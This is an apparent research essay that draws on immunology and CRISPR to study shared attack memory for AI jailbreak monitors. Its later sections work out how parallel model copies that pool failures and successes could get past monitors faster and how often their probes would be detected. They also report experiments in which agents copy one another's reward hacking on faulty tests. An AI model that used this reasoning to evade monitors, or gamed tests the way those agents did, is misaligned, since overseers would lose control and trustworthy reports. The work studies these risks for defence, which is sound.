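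Some of the resulting cells become plasma cells, which release antibodies (free-floating copies of the receptor) into the blood. Others become memory cells, which circulate for years. T cells, another kind of white blood cell, also form memory cells, but their receptors don't go through these rounds of mutation.

A first response takes one to two weeks, and the virus multiplies in the meantime. The second response is faster because memory cells start dividing one to two days sooner than new cells would, and two to three times as many of them join in. Both kinds of cell then double in number about every half day to two days, so new cells would need 1 to 1.6 doublings, or roughly half a day to three days, to make up the difference in numbers. Including the earlier start, memory cells are 1.5 to 5 days ahead.

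Immune memory stays in the body that formed it. Someone who has recovered from measles cannot give their memory cells to a neighbour. A mother passes antibodies to her baby, but not the cells that make them, so this protection fades within months.

Vaccination is the usual way to share what one body has learned about a pathogen (a virus or other cause of disease). Scientists collect the pathogen from patients, and manufacturers use it to make something harmless that resembles it. Each vaccinated person's body then builds its own memory. Sharing a vaccine is therefore more like sharing the text of a jailbreak than sharing a trained classifier, because every receiver has to do its own training.

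### The influenza network

The World Health Organization's network of influenza laboratories is the nearest thing in medicine to a shared attack memory. National centres collect viruses from patients, and reference laboratories analyse them. Twice a year, experts review the results and recommend which viruses the next season's vaccines should resemble (WHO, 2026). They also look at animal influenza viruses that might start a pandemic.

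This pooled memory is slow. Manufacturers need months to produce the vaccine, so the experts met in September 2026 to choose viruses for the southern hemisphere's 2027 season. The virus keeps changing during those months.

That caused concern in the northern winter of 2025/26. The vaccine contained one form of the influenza A(H3N2) virus, but a descendant called subclade K had become dominant by the start of the season. In Canada, *Interim 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness estimates* (Separovic, Sabaiduc and colleagues, 2026) classed 102 of 112 tested H3N2 viruses (91%) as mismatched to the vaccine.

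The vaccine still worked moderately well. The researchers studied people who had seen a doctor about a respiratory illness, and compared those who had H3N2 with those who did not have influenza. Among the H3N2 patients, 303 had received the vaccine and 1,393 had not. Among the others, 739 had received it and 2,013 had not. The estimate of effectiveness comes from comparing the two ratios:

1 − (303 / 1,393) / (739 / 2,013) = 41%

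After adjustment for age and other differences, vaccination cut the risk of seeing a doctor with H3N2 by about 40%. Of the network's eight earlier mid-season estimates for H3N2, two were below 20%, three were 40–45% and three were 54–62%, so this was an ordinary year despite the mismatch.

Vaccine effectiveness varied elsewhere. Lucaccioni, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance*, report 25–45% against all influenza A viruses in Europe, and 47–72% among children. *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K* estimates 23.5% for Beijing. *Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K Activity in Australia in 2025* estimates 50% against subclade K, but from so few cases that the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 73%.

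The laboratory test may have been misleading because it uses blood from ferrets that have had influenza only once. Most people have been exposed to many influenza viruses and have a wider range of antibodies. A developer could make a similar mistake by measuring how closely a new jailbreak resembles the stored ones. Running the new jailbreak against the updated monitor is a better test.

### Drift

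An antibody binds to a small patch on the virus. A mutation can change the patch's shape or cover it with a sugar molecule, so the antibody binds poorly or not at all. Separovic and colleagues cite a preliminary analysis of blood from 277 hospital patients in Hong Kong. About 52% had detectable antibodies that blocked an older relative of subclade K, but only 18% had any that blocked subclade K itself.

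*JailbreaksOverTime* showed that AI monitors have the same problem. But developers can respond faster than vaccine makers. Sangfor can update its monitor in about a day and install the new version for every user, whereas only about a third of adults in Canada get an influenza vaccine.

### The first infection

When a virus returns in a changed form, memory cells from an earlier infection may respond before new cells can. Their antibodies may fit the changed virus poorly, and this early response can suppress a new one that would have fitted better. Immunologists call this original antigenic sin.

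Schnaack and Nourmohammad give the example of a new H1N1 influenza virus that spread around the world in 2009. Some people who had caught older H1N1 viruses as children produced antibodies mainly against the few patches that the old and new viruses shared. By the winter of 2013–14 the virus had mutated in those patches, and it hit middle-aged people unusually hard.

Early infections can also help. In the Canadian study, people aged 30 or over made up 62% of the unvaccinated patients without influenza, but only 37% of those with H3N2. Separovic and colleagues suggest that older people's first infections trained their immune systems to attack a patch on the virus that sugar molecules began to cover in 1997. The virus has recently lost some of those sugars, so the old antibodies may work again. This is a hypothesis, since older people also differ in other ways, such as how many influenza viruses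 they have been exposed to.

Leng and colleagues' monitor showed something like original antigenic sin. Its two AI agents caught fewer encoded attacks when they saw a label based on stored attacks before judging a message. A developer can fix this by hiding the label from the agents or retraining the monitor from scratch, but a body cannot undo its first infections. The Canadian results also suggest keeping old attack records, because an attack that has gone out of use may come back.

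### Dengue

A weak immune memory of dengue can be worse than none. There are four types of dengue virus, and infection with one leaves antibodies that also bind to the others, though less well. Enough of these antibodies can block the virus, but a smaller number may attach to it without disabling it. The virus multiplies inside some immune cells that take in anything with antibodies attached, so the antibodies help it get in.

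In *Antibody-dependent enhancement of severe dengue disease in humans*, Katzelnick, Gresh and colleagues (2017) looked for this effect in 6,684 children in Nicaragua, some of whom they followed for up to 12 years. They measured antibody levels by diluting blood samples until the antibodies had no detectable effect. A level of 1:80 means the sample could be diluted 80-fold before reaching that point, so a larger second number means more antibodies. The table shows the estimated risk of the most severe form of dengue over the 12 years.

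| Antibodies before infection | Estimated risk of severe dengue |
|---|---|
| None, no earlier dengue | 1.6% |
| Below 1:21, after earlier dengue | 6.6% |
| 1:21 to 1:80 | 11.4% |
| Above 1:1,280 | 1.5% |

At any given time, children in the third row were 7.6 times as likely to develop severe dengue as children who had never had the virus. The researchers saw this danger only when they looked at severe cases separately. For dengue of any severity, antibody levels above 1:320 gave protection and low levels made little difference.

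Most monitors have nothing like this, because their checks don't strengthen the attacks they miss. The closest parallel might be an AI agent that forwards a suspicious email to another agent for inspection. If the second agent obeys the instructions hidden in the email, the defence has spread the attack.

The way Katzelnick and colleagues measured the risk applies more widely. A monitor could reduce the number of successful attacks while making the worst ones more likely, for example if developers rely on it and remove other checks. An overall attack success rate would not show that increase.

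### Waning

Antibodies also decline. In the Nicaraguan children, dengue antibodies halved about every four years. A child who starts at 1:640 would be at 1:80 after 12 years, the upper edge of the most dangerous range. Many children start lower, and an estimated 22% were in that range three years after an infection.

Babies can pass through it faster, as their mothers' antibodies disappear. Severe dengue is more common than expected in babies aged 6 to 12 months. *Maternally derived antibody titer dynamics and risk of hospitalized infant dengue disease* compared several explanations and found that harmful antibodies best explained the ages at which babies went to hospital.

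A database keeps its records, but a monitor trained on them can lose what it learned if a developer retrains it only on newer attacks. Sangfor avoids this by keeping examples of every earlier threat in the training set.

Remembering every attack may not be worthwhile. Graw, Magnus and Regoes (2010), in *Theoretical analysis of the evolution of immune memory*, simulated animals with memories of different sizes. Even when maintaining memory carried no penalty, making it larger helped less and less. The best number of different pathogens to remember depended on the chance of catching the same one again, rather than on how common each pathogen was. By that reasoning, a defender with limited space should keep records of the attacks that are most likely to return.

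### How specific should a memory be?

Receptors that bind very tightly to one form of a virus tend to be rigid, so they bind poorly to other forms. Schnaack and Nourmohammad studied which kind a body should store. In one version of their model, the strength of binding is

strength = α × e^(−(αd)²)

where d is how far the virus has changed since the body made the receptor, and α is how specific the receptor is. The table sets the most specific receptor's α to 1 and compares it with a receptor half as specific.

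| Change in the virus (d) | Specific receptor (α = 1) | Broad receptor (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The specific receptor is better until the virus has changed by about 1. In the model, the virus changes in a random direction between infections, so some changes partly cancel out and its typical total change grows with the square root of the number of infections. The broad receptor becomes better only after about 90 infections if the virus changes by 0.1 each time, but by the fourth infection if it changes by 0.5.

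The full model also includes how long the body relies on memory before it starts a new response. Waiting gives memory time to work, but if memory fails, the virus has had longer to multiply. The best strategy depended on how much the virus changed between infections, on the same scale as in the table:

- Below about 0.2, the body should store very specific memories.
- Between about 0.2 and 0.6, it should store broader ones, and give them less time before starting a new response.
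- Above about 0.6, memory is of little use and the body should start again each time.

The body faces both slow-changing viruses, such as chickenpox, and fast-changing ones, such as influenza. When Schnaack and Nourmohammad simulated a wide mixture of viruses, the best memory contained two groups of receptors, one very specific and the other about half as specific. Human memory cells also include a broad type and a more specific type. The model could explain why the body makes many of its memory cells early in an infection, before their receptors have become very specific.

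The thresholds come from simulations, and nobody has measured them in people. The researchers found some support for another prediction, that animals with shorter lives should have broader memories. Mouse memory receptors look more like unrefined receptors than human memory receptors do.

This is a reason for a monitor to store both exact texts, which catch copied jailbreaks, and descriptions of methods, which catch reworded ones. Receptors become less broad as they bind more tightly because of the physics of proteins, but a monitor with enough training examples can recognise both the original attack and reworded versions, as Peng and colleagues showed. The main risk of making a monitor broader is that it may block harmless messages.

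A few antibodies, however, work against many forms of HIV or influenza because they bind to parts that the virus cannot easily change without harming itself. Active monitoring in *JailbreaksOverTime* is similar because it looks for the harmful replies that every jailbreak has to produce.

### Bacteria with one memory or many

Many bacteria record attacks in their own DNA, using a system called CRISPR. When a virus infects a bacterium, the bacterium can store a short piece of the virus's DNA. If the virus returns, the bacterium uses copies of that piece to find and cut the matching DNA. The bacterium's descendants inherit the stored piece. However, a virus can escape through a single mutation in the part of its DNA that matches the piece.

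van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016), in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, tested whether it matters if all the bacteria in a population have the same memory. They isolated 48 strains of one species. Every strain was immune to the same virus, but each had its own memory of it. The researchers then grew populations with 1, 6, 12, 24 or 48 of these strains, added the virus and followed it for three days.

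| | One memory | 48 memories |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the virus | Stayed common in 44 of 48 populations | Died out quickly in every population |
| Viruses that escaped a memory | Appeared in 43 of 48 populations | None detected |

The researchers also detected no escape with 24 memories. With 6 or 12, viruses escaped less often than with one.

A rough calculation shows why it helps for bacteria to have different memories. Suppose a mutant virus can infect only bacteria that have one particular memory, and each infection releases 30 new viruses. If all the bacteria have that memory, each virus leaves 30 descendants. If only one in 48 has it, the other 47 destroy any virus that enters them, so each virus leaves an average of about 0.6 descendants (30 / 48), and the mutant dies out.

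Van Houte and colleagues also compared each mixture with its best strain grown alone. The mixtures did better, with a growth advantage of about 50%, which suggests that they don't do well just because they are more likely to contain one very good memory.

A virus carrying a gene that blocks CRISPR itself survived however many different memories the bacteria had. Similarly, an attacker who finds a bug in the software around a classifier can get past the classifier's whole memory.

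### Stacking memories

In *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, Gandon, Guillemet and colleagues (2024) compared variety with stacking, which means giving every bacterium more than one memory. They used two memories, A and B, and made 90% of the bacteria in each population immune. In some populations, half of the immune bacteria had A and half had B. In others, all the immune bacteria had both. A third group of populations mixed bacteria that had both with bacteria that had only one.

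Viruses escaped least often when every immune bacterium had both memories. A new copy of the virus has about a 2.8 in 10 million chance of escaping one memory, so about 280 in a billion new copies would escape memory A. If escaping memory B is equally rare and independent of escaping A, the expected number of those billion copies that escape both is about 0.00008.

When some bacteria had only A and others only B, the virus could escape the two memories one at a time. Viruses that had escaped both were most common in these populations. The third group generally fell in between, but populations that mixed A-only bacteria with bacteria that had both memories did no better than those that mixed A-only with B-only, probably because A was easier to escape.

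These results don't contradict van Houte and colleagues. Having different memories in different bacteria is better than having the same single memory in all of them, and giving every bacterium the same set of several memories is better still. For AI, this favours giving every service all the attack records over leaving each with only its own.

But stacking defences works only if the attacker has to defeat each one separately. Two records in one classifier may not force the attacker to do that, because one new disguise could get past both. A check on the user's message and a separate check on the model's reply are more like two memories in one bacterium.

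### Partial protection and groups of attackers

A virus's chance of escaping immunity also depends on how many bacteria are immune. Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018) found in *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations* that viruses were most likely to evolve an escape when an intermediate share of the bacteria were immune. If few are immune, escaping gives the virus little advantage. If nearly all are, the virus has too few unprotected bacteria to multiply in, so it produces too few copies for an escape to be likely.

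Updating a monitor on only some services might create a similar risk. Attackers could keep earning money from the services that had not yet updated, which would give them the means and a reason to work on attacks against the updated ones. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI.

Viruses can also benefit from one another's failures. Landsberger, Gandon and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-CRISPR Phages Cooperate to Overcome CRISPR-Cas Immunity*, studied viruses with a gene that only partly blocks CRISPR. A failed infection by such a virus can temporarily weaken the bacterium's defences, which helps the next virus.

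This made the outcome depend on how many viruses the researchers added. Against bacteria with two memories of the virus, a strain with a strong blocking gene needed at least about 100,000 viruses to spread, and died out with fewer. A strain with a weaker gene needed about 100 times as many. Against bacteria with five memories, both strains needed about ten times as many as they did against bacteria with two.

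A failed probe does not usually weaken an AI monitor, but the next attacker can use the failure to learn what to avoid. If attackers share their results, a large group might succeed where the same people working separately would give up. It is unknown whether there is a sharp threshold, as there was for these viruses.

Laboratory populations are much simpler than natural ones. *Dynamics of CRISPR-mediated virus–host interactions in the human gut microbiome* reports that viruses in the human gut became less common after bacteria stored a piece of the viruses' DNA, but about half of the targeted viruses were still detectable. In the experiment described in *Effects of Phage Genetic Diversity on CRISPR-Immunity Evolution*, genetically varied groups of viruses overcame the bacteria's immune memory more easily than genetically uniform groups did.

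### Attacks on the body's own tissue

Because the body makes receptors partly at random, some of them bind to its own proteins. A check in the thymus, an organ in the chest, destroys many of the T cells that react to the body. Some survive and can cause disease. In type 1 diabetes, for example, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin.

Bacteria can also attack themselves by mistake. Some carry the DNA of old viruses within their own, and if a piece of viral DNA stored by CRISPR partly matches it, CRISPR can attack the bacterium. In experiments, this did enough damage that populations lost CRISPR altogether.

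The counterpart in a monitor is a false positive, and it can end the same way, because a company whose monitor keeps blocking its own customers may switch it off. But a monitor has to allow harmless messages that nobody has written before, whereas an immune system has to tolerate the body's roughly 100,000 kinds of protein, which stay much the same throughout life.

### Computer immune systems

In 1994 a group of computer scientists and an immunologist copied the check in the thymus to detect computer viruses. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, wanted to notice any change to a program, including changes made by viruses that nobody had seen before. Their method has four steps:

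1. Split the program into short strings of equal length.
2. Generate random strings of the same length.
3. Discard every random string that matches part of the program. The rest become detectors.
4. Compare the program with the detectors regularly. If one of them matches, something has changed.

Two strings match if they agree in enough neighbouring positions. Suppose the program consists of 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and two neighbouring positions are enough. The random string 1100 ends in the same two digits as 0000, so the method discards it. The string 1101 matches none of the four, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0011 to 0101, the new string's last three digits match the detector's, and the system raises an alarm.

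In small tests, the method caught a real virus called Timid in essentially every trial with ten detectors. Each computer could also have its own random detectors, so a virus that got past one computer might not get past the next. In one test, 50 detectors missed a single-character change 62% of the time. If five computers had independent sets of 50, all five would miss it about 9% of the time (0.62⁵).

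Making the detectors was the problem. The more data there is to protect, the more likely a random string is to match some of it, so the method discards more and more candidates. If p is the chance that two random strings match, and the program has N strings, then

candidates needed = detectors wanted / (1 − p)^N

In the main test, p was about 0.05 and the researchers wanted 46 detectors.

| Data protected | Candidates needed |
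|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 69 |
| 256 bytes | 1,253 |
| 512 bytes | 34,915 |

By the formula, one kilobyte would take about 24 million candidate detectors, and two kilobytes about 13 trillion. A stricter definition of a match slows this growth, but each detector then covers less, so the system needs more of them. For some kinds of detector, a later solution described in Textor's *Negative Selection Algorithms* represents all the valid ones in compressed form instead of generating them one at a time.

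The method also needs normal activity to stay the same, and faster computation doesn't solve that problem. A finished program rarely changes, but a chatbot's harmless traffic changes every day, so a detector for anything new would flag much of it.

Forrest and colleagues also pointed out that someone could build a virus entirely from pieces of the program it attacks. The detectors would miss it because the method had discarded every detector that matched those pieces. They suggested splitting the program into strings of a different length on each computer, so that fewer pieces would work on every computer.

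### Where the analogy breaks

Real viruses couldn't plan such an attack, because they mutate at random and most mutations are useless or harmful to the virus. At the rate in Gandon and colleagues' experiments, a virus makes about 3.6 million copies of itself for each one that escapes a single memory. But an attacker who understands the defence can choose a change that works, as Munirathinam did by using synonyms missing from a detector's public list.

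This weakens the case for stacking defences. A virus extremely rarely escapes two memories at once because it needs two lucky mutations in the same copy, but a person can test changes to an attack's wording and format separately, then combine them. Variety may also help less against people. A virus that enters the wrong bacterium is destroyed, but an attacker whose jailbreak fails on one service can try it on the next.

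Defenders can reason too. A developer can work out why an attack succeeded, prepare for versions that nobody has used yet, and test an update before releasing it. The immune system can do none of this. A company can also copy an improved monitor to all its services within minutes, whereas the immune system can't send its memory cells to other bodies.

Attackers can copy what they learn just as easily, whereas a virus passes an escape mutation mainly to its descendants, and only sometimes to other viruses infecting the same cell.

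## How much do many copies of a model gain by pooling what they learn?

Many copies of a model have three advantages over one. They can try different approaches at the same time, they can skip approaches that failed for another copy, and once one copy succeeds, the rest can use its method. Searching in parallel needs hardly any shared memory. Reusing a success saves the most work when many targets share a weakness. A record of failures halves the work if the copies choose approaches at random, but saves far more if they would otherwise all try the same things.

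### A search among 1,000 approaches

Suppose exactly one of an attacker's 1,000 approaches gets past a monitor, and the attacker has no evidence about which one. Each copy of the model tries one approach an hour.

A copy that picks at random and keeps no record has a 1 in 1,000 chance with every probe, so it needs 1,000 probes on average. A copy that records its failures and never repeats them is equally likely to succeed on its first probe, its last or any in between, so its average is

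(1 + 1,000) / 2 = 500.5

The table shows the average time to the first success for one copy and for a hundred. The last row assumes that no two copies pick the same approach in the same hour.

| | One copy | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 1,000 hours | 10.5 hours |
| Each copy records its own failures | 500.5 hours | 10.4 hours |
| All copies share one record | 500.5 hours | 5.5 hours |

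A hundred copies are roughly 100 times as fast as one copy, whether they keep no record (95 times) or share a record (91 times). Private records barely help them, because each copy makes only about ten probes and rarely repeats itself. Most of the wasted probes repeat other copies' failures, and a private record can't prevent this repetition.

The attacker could also reach 5.5 hours without a shared record, by giving each copy ten approaches of its own at the start. This is more fragile, because if one copy loses its account, no other copy tries its ten approaches. With a shared record, the other copies can take them over.

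The record saves less when more approaches work. If m of N approaches work, the average number of probes needed to find one is N / m with repeats and (N + 1) / (m + 1) without them. If ten of the 1,000 work, those averages are 100 and 91, so the record saves only 9%.

A record of failures would save many more probes if each failure came with an explanation. If every failed probe ruled out half of the remaining approaches, ten probes would narrow 1,024 approaches to one. That gives developers a reason to have a monitor block a message without saying why, although harmless users would like to know.

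### Using one success everywhere

Now suppose 100 services run the same monitor, so the same approach works on all of them. Each copy attacks a different service and records its own failures.

| What the copies share | Total probes | Hours until all 100 services are open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,050 | 991 |
| Successes only | 1,140 | 11.4 |
| Successes and failures | 650 | 6.5 |

Sharing successes cuts the number of probes 44-fold, because once one copy has found the answer, the other 99 need only one more probe each. Sharing failures as well cuts the remaining probes by slightly less than half.

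This saving disappears if the services have different weaknesses. A note of what worked on one service would then be useless on the next, and a note of what failed could lead other copies to skip an approach that would have worked. Diversity protected the bacteria with 48 different memories in van Houte and colleagues' experiment in the same way.

### Copies with the same habits

Real copies of a model often make the same choice rather than choosing at random. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents started a programming project at the same moment, and 18 gave their first piece of work the same name. In another trial, agents could build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. They could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

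Copies that duplicate each other's work can lose the benefit of working in parallel. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of a model write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. When they reached one large task that nobody had divided up, every copy found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. The 16 copies achieved no more than one would have until Carlini gave each a different random part of the task.

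If the hundred copies in the example all worked through the 1,000 approaches in the same order, they would take 500.5 hours, the same as a single copy. Coordination would cut this to 5.5 hours, making identical copies 91 times faster, whereas it would make copies that choose at random only about twice as fast. But the copies would have to share their plans as well as their failures, since copies that start together have no failures to read about yet. Carlini's copies shared their plans by writing a short file to claim a task before starting it.

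Copies that cannot communicate can still avoid some of the duplication by searching in different random orders. Fraigniaud (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, worked out the limit for an ordered list, such as one that starts with the most promising approaches. If k searchers divide the list between them, they are k times as fast as one. Without any coordination, the best possible speed-up is

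(k / 4) × (1 + 1/k)²

For 100 copies this is 25.5, so doing without communication costs them a factor of about four.

No amount of coordination helps if the approach that works is one that none of the copies would think of. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two agents with different models, instructions or tools could answer questions as well as 16 identical ones, or better. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated how many independent forecasters a group of N identical agents is worth:

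effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. It was about 0.7 for copies of one small model, so 40 copies were worth only 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing two models raised this to about 2.3.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for an attacker, because an attacker's search succeeds if just one copy tries something that works, whereas a group forecast goes wrong when most members make the same mistake.

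### Experiments on shared experience

Agents also gain from one another's records on ordinary tasks, though by much less than the hundred copies in the example. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on 34 models a shared store of step-by-step records of tasks that agents had completed. On simulated household tasks, the average success rate rose from 47% to 55%, and to 64% when a trained ranking system chose which record to show. On web tasks, it rose from 18% to 20%, or about two more tasks out of 88.

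Kim and colleagues compared these agents with agents that had no memory, so some of the gain may come from having records rather than from pooling them. Pooling did bring useful variety, however. Three contributors supplied 98.6% of the household records, but nearly a third of the records the system retrieved came from the other 31.

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, made a more direct comparison, using coding agents that improve by rewriting their own software. In one system, each new agent learned only from its own line of ancestors. In the other, agents worked in pairs and learned from both partners' changes, logs and results, including those from failed tasks. Both systems produced a similar number of agents. On one coding test, the success rate was 71.0% with sharing and 56.7% without it. On another, it was 88.3% with sharing and 68.3% without it. The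 systems also differed in how they chose which agents to build on, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic ran a test closer to a search for weaknesses. It asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and compared them with agents working alone on sections of code assigned in advance. The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the group processed four times as much text and searched more widely. In the code that both searched, the cost per flaw was similar.

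We would expect this result from the example, because assigning sections in advance prevents duplication about as well as a shared record does, and reuse doesn't help when every flaw counts only once. The group also found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so there is no clear sign that its accumulated notes made it faster, although the easiest flaws may have been running out, which could have hidden any speedup. Anthropic still expects groups that coordinate and specialise to do better than separate agents in future.

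### Lessons from failures

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compared lessons from successes with lessons from failures, using an agent that had to find the right software tools for a user's request. Each row covers 720 tasks.

| Lessons in memory | Correct answers | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 6.1 |
| From failures | 71.0% | 6.3 |
| From successes | 72.2% | 5.4 |
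| From both | 73.2% | 5.5 |

All three kinds of memory helped, but the differences in accuracy between them were small enough to be due to chance. Lessons from failures led the agent to look more widely for tools, and lessons from successes helped it finish sooner. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports a different order on two other tests. Failed runs alone helped more than successful runs alone, and both together again worked best.

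These agents stored both what had failed and advice on what to do instead, which is probably why they gained more from failures than the copies in the example did.

Lessons also lose some of their value when another agent uses them. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, an agent with no memory got 72% of answers right on two users' tasks. It got 75% with fixed lessons from a user who had mostly different tasks, and 78% with lessons from the same user's tasks. Once the agent could update the borrowed lessons as it worked, they were as good as its own.

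Lessons can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents that had done a similar task before the software they relied on changed. This old experience lowered their success rate by 54 percentage points, to 46%. Updating a monitor could make an attacker's notes similarly misleading. A copy can find out with one probe that an approach no longer works. An outdated record of a failure may harm the attacker more, because the copies would keep avoiding an approach that the new monitor lets through.

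### How cheating spreads between agents

A shared success is useful only if the other copies act on it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how readily agents copy one another's cheating. Most of the agents were copies of a single OpenAI model.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any problem they couldn't solve. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record showed only honest work.

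Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network to cheat from the start. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated.

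This is evidence that behaviour spreads, but not that groups of agents are better at discovering exploits. In most of the experiments, Vaid supplied the first cheat, and the other agents saw its code in the record. They also didn't have to search for the cheat, because any agent could read the faulty test and see what answer would pass. Finding a gap in an unfamiliar monitor may take thousands of probes.

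The agents mainly picked up a willingness to cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, even though the code in the record was the same. The willingness did not pass easily through written notes. When new agents took over with only an earlier agent's notes and a new problem, 39% cheated if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

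Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An attacker can tell copies to use a method that worked, so the copies' willingness to use it matters mainly if the model tends to refuse. The experiments did not test whether reading about other copies' successful attacks makes a model less likely to refuse.

### Scale in practice

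Outsiders can already query a model millions of times. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude by distillation, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. One of the companies, MiniMax, accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new one within 24 hours.

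Sixteen million is about 80 times the 198,000 attempts in which Anthropic's red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability. The comparison is only a rough guide to what an attacker could do, because many of the companies' queries looked harmless one at a time, whereas a monitor would flag many of an attacker's probes. The case is also evidence of parallel work rather than pooled learning, because the accounts were collecting answers and Anthropic does not report that they learned from one another's failures.

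Attackers are also using AI agents to break into computer networks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reports in its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) that it has responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the alert, the tools let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try a greater variety of routes, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they target.

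One would expect these benefits from working in parallel and reusing known methods. CISA does not say whether the agents share notes. Its description also applies to what attackers have been doing, and it doesn't set a limit on what models can do, since Anthropic's 45 agents found hundreds of new flaws.

There may already be an exception. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) mentions an Amazon report that hackers allegedly used one of these tools to discover a previously unknown flaw while breaking into several universities in Asia. It also cites Canadian officials who dealt with attacks in which the attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it.

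### What probing costs

Probes cost money, which makes a shared record more valuable. Carlini's project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. If a probe also cost $10, the hundred copies would spend about $500,000 to get into all 100 services without sharing anything, and about $6,500 if they shared both successes and failures. If a probe were a short message that cost one cent, those totals would fall to about $500 and $6.50. The attacker would then have little financial reason to keep a record, although keeping one would still save time.

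Probes also leave logs. If each probe has a 1% chance of drawing a defender's attention, a hundred copies with a shared record, which make about 550 probes before the first success, would draw attention five or six times on average. The chance that all 550 go unnoticed is about 0.4% (0.99⁵⁵⁰). Working in parallel doesn't improve these odds, because it shortens the search without reducing the number of probes.

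A detection sets the attacker back further if the defender can link accounts. A defender who treats each account separately might close five or six of the hundred, while one who can link them can close them all after a single detection. Anthropic linked accounts in the mass-query campaigns through signs such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and it shares technical signs like these with other AI developers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running.

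Copies with the same habits may be easier to link, because they tend to send similar messages. CISA advises defenders to watch for high-volume bursts of activity, but a single service may not receive one. In the example with 100 services, each service receives only five or six probes before one of the copies succeeds. A defender would need logs from many of the services to notice that there had been 550 probes.

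The defender can also learn from failed probes. Sangfor's system looks for groups of at least 30 unusual messages, and 550 related probes could easily form such a group. The developer could then start training the monitor on that attack family before any probe succeeds. The monitor already blocks these messages, so they are less useful for training than a successful attack.

Each time an attacker reuses a successful method, defenders get another chance to record it. If each use has a 5% chance of alerting somebody, a single use will probably go unnoticed, but the chance that a hundred uses all go unnoticed is only 0.6%. An attacker who gives a new method to every copy therefore gains the most from it immediately, but is also likely to lose it sooner.

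## How can a shared memory harm the defenders who rely on it?

A shared memory spreads mistakes as easily as warnings, so one false record can make every member block harmless messages. If the memory leaks, attackers learn which methods the defenders know. Members who rely on the same records may miss the same attacks, and old records can lead them to block uses that have become normal. Defenders can reduce all these risks, but most remedies slow sharing or leave some members exposed for longer.

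### False records

Suppose the members of a group handle 10 million messages a day between them, and 100 of these are attacks. Their monitor catches all 100 and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it also flags about 10,000 harmless messages. The share of alerts that are real is

100 / (100 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

If the members automatically shared every flagged message as an attack record, about 99% of their records would be false. The false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%, for even half of the records to be real. A monitor that flags so little would probably miss more attacks. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared language models as monitors and found that the models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54.

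One harmless message recorded as an attack can affect many others. A service that looks up similar past attacks will block harmless messages that resemble it. A service that writes a thousand variants of each record may train its monitor on a thousand harmless messages labelled as attacks. The retrained monitor then flags more messages of that kind, which adds more false records to the memory.

Some harmless users would be wrongly flagged much more often than others. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested monitors on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection. One monitor flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, although two other monitors flagged none. People who teach computer security or test their own chatbots often write messages like these.

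Keeping only the verdicts that the monitor is confident about would still leave mislabelled attacks in the training data. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), when prompt-injection detectors miss an attack, they label it harmless with near-certainty. The attacks that two widely used detectors missed were also about as likely to succeed as those they caught (39–44% compared with 37–46%). Weekly self-training worked well in *JailbreaksOverTime*, but it started with good labels and the attacks changed gradually.

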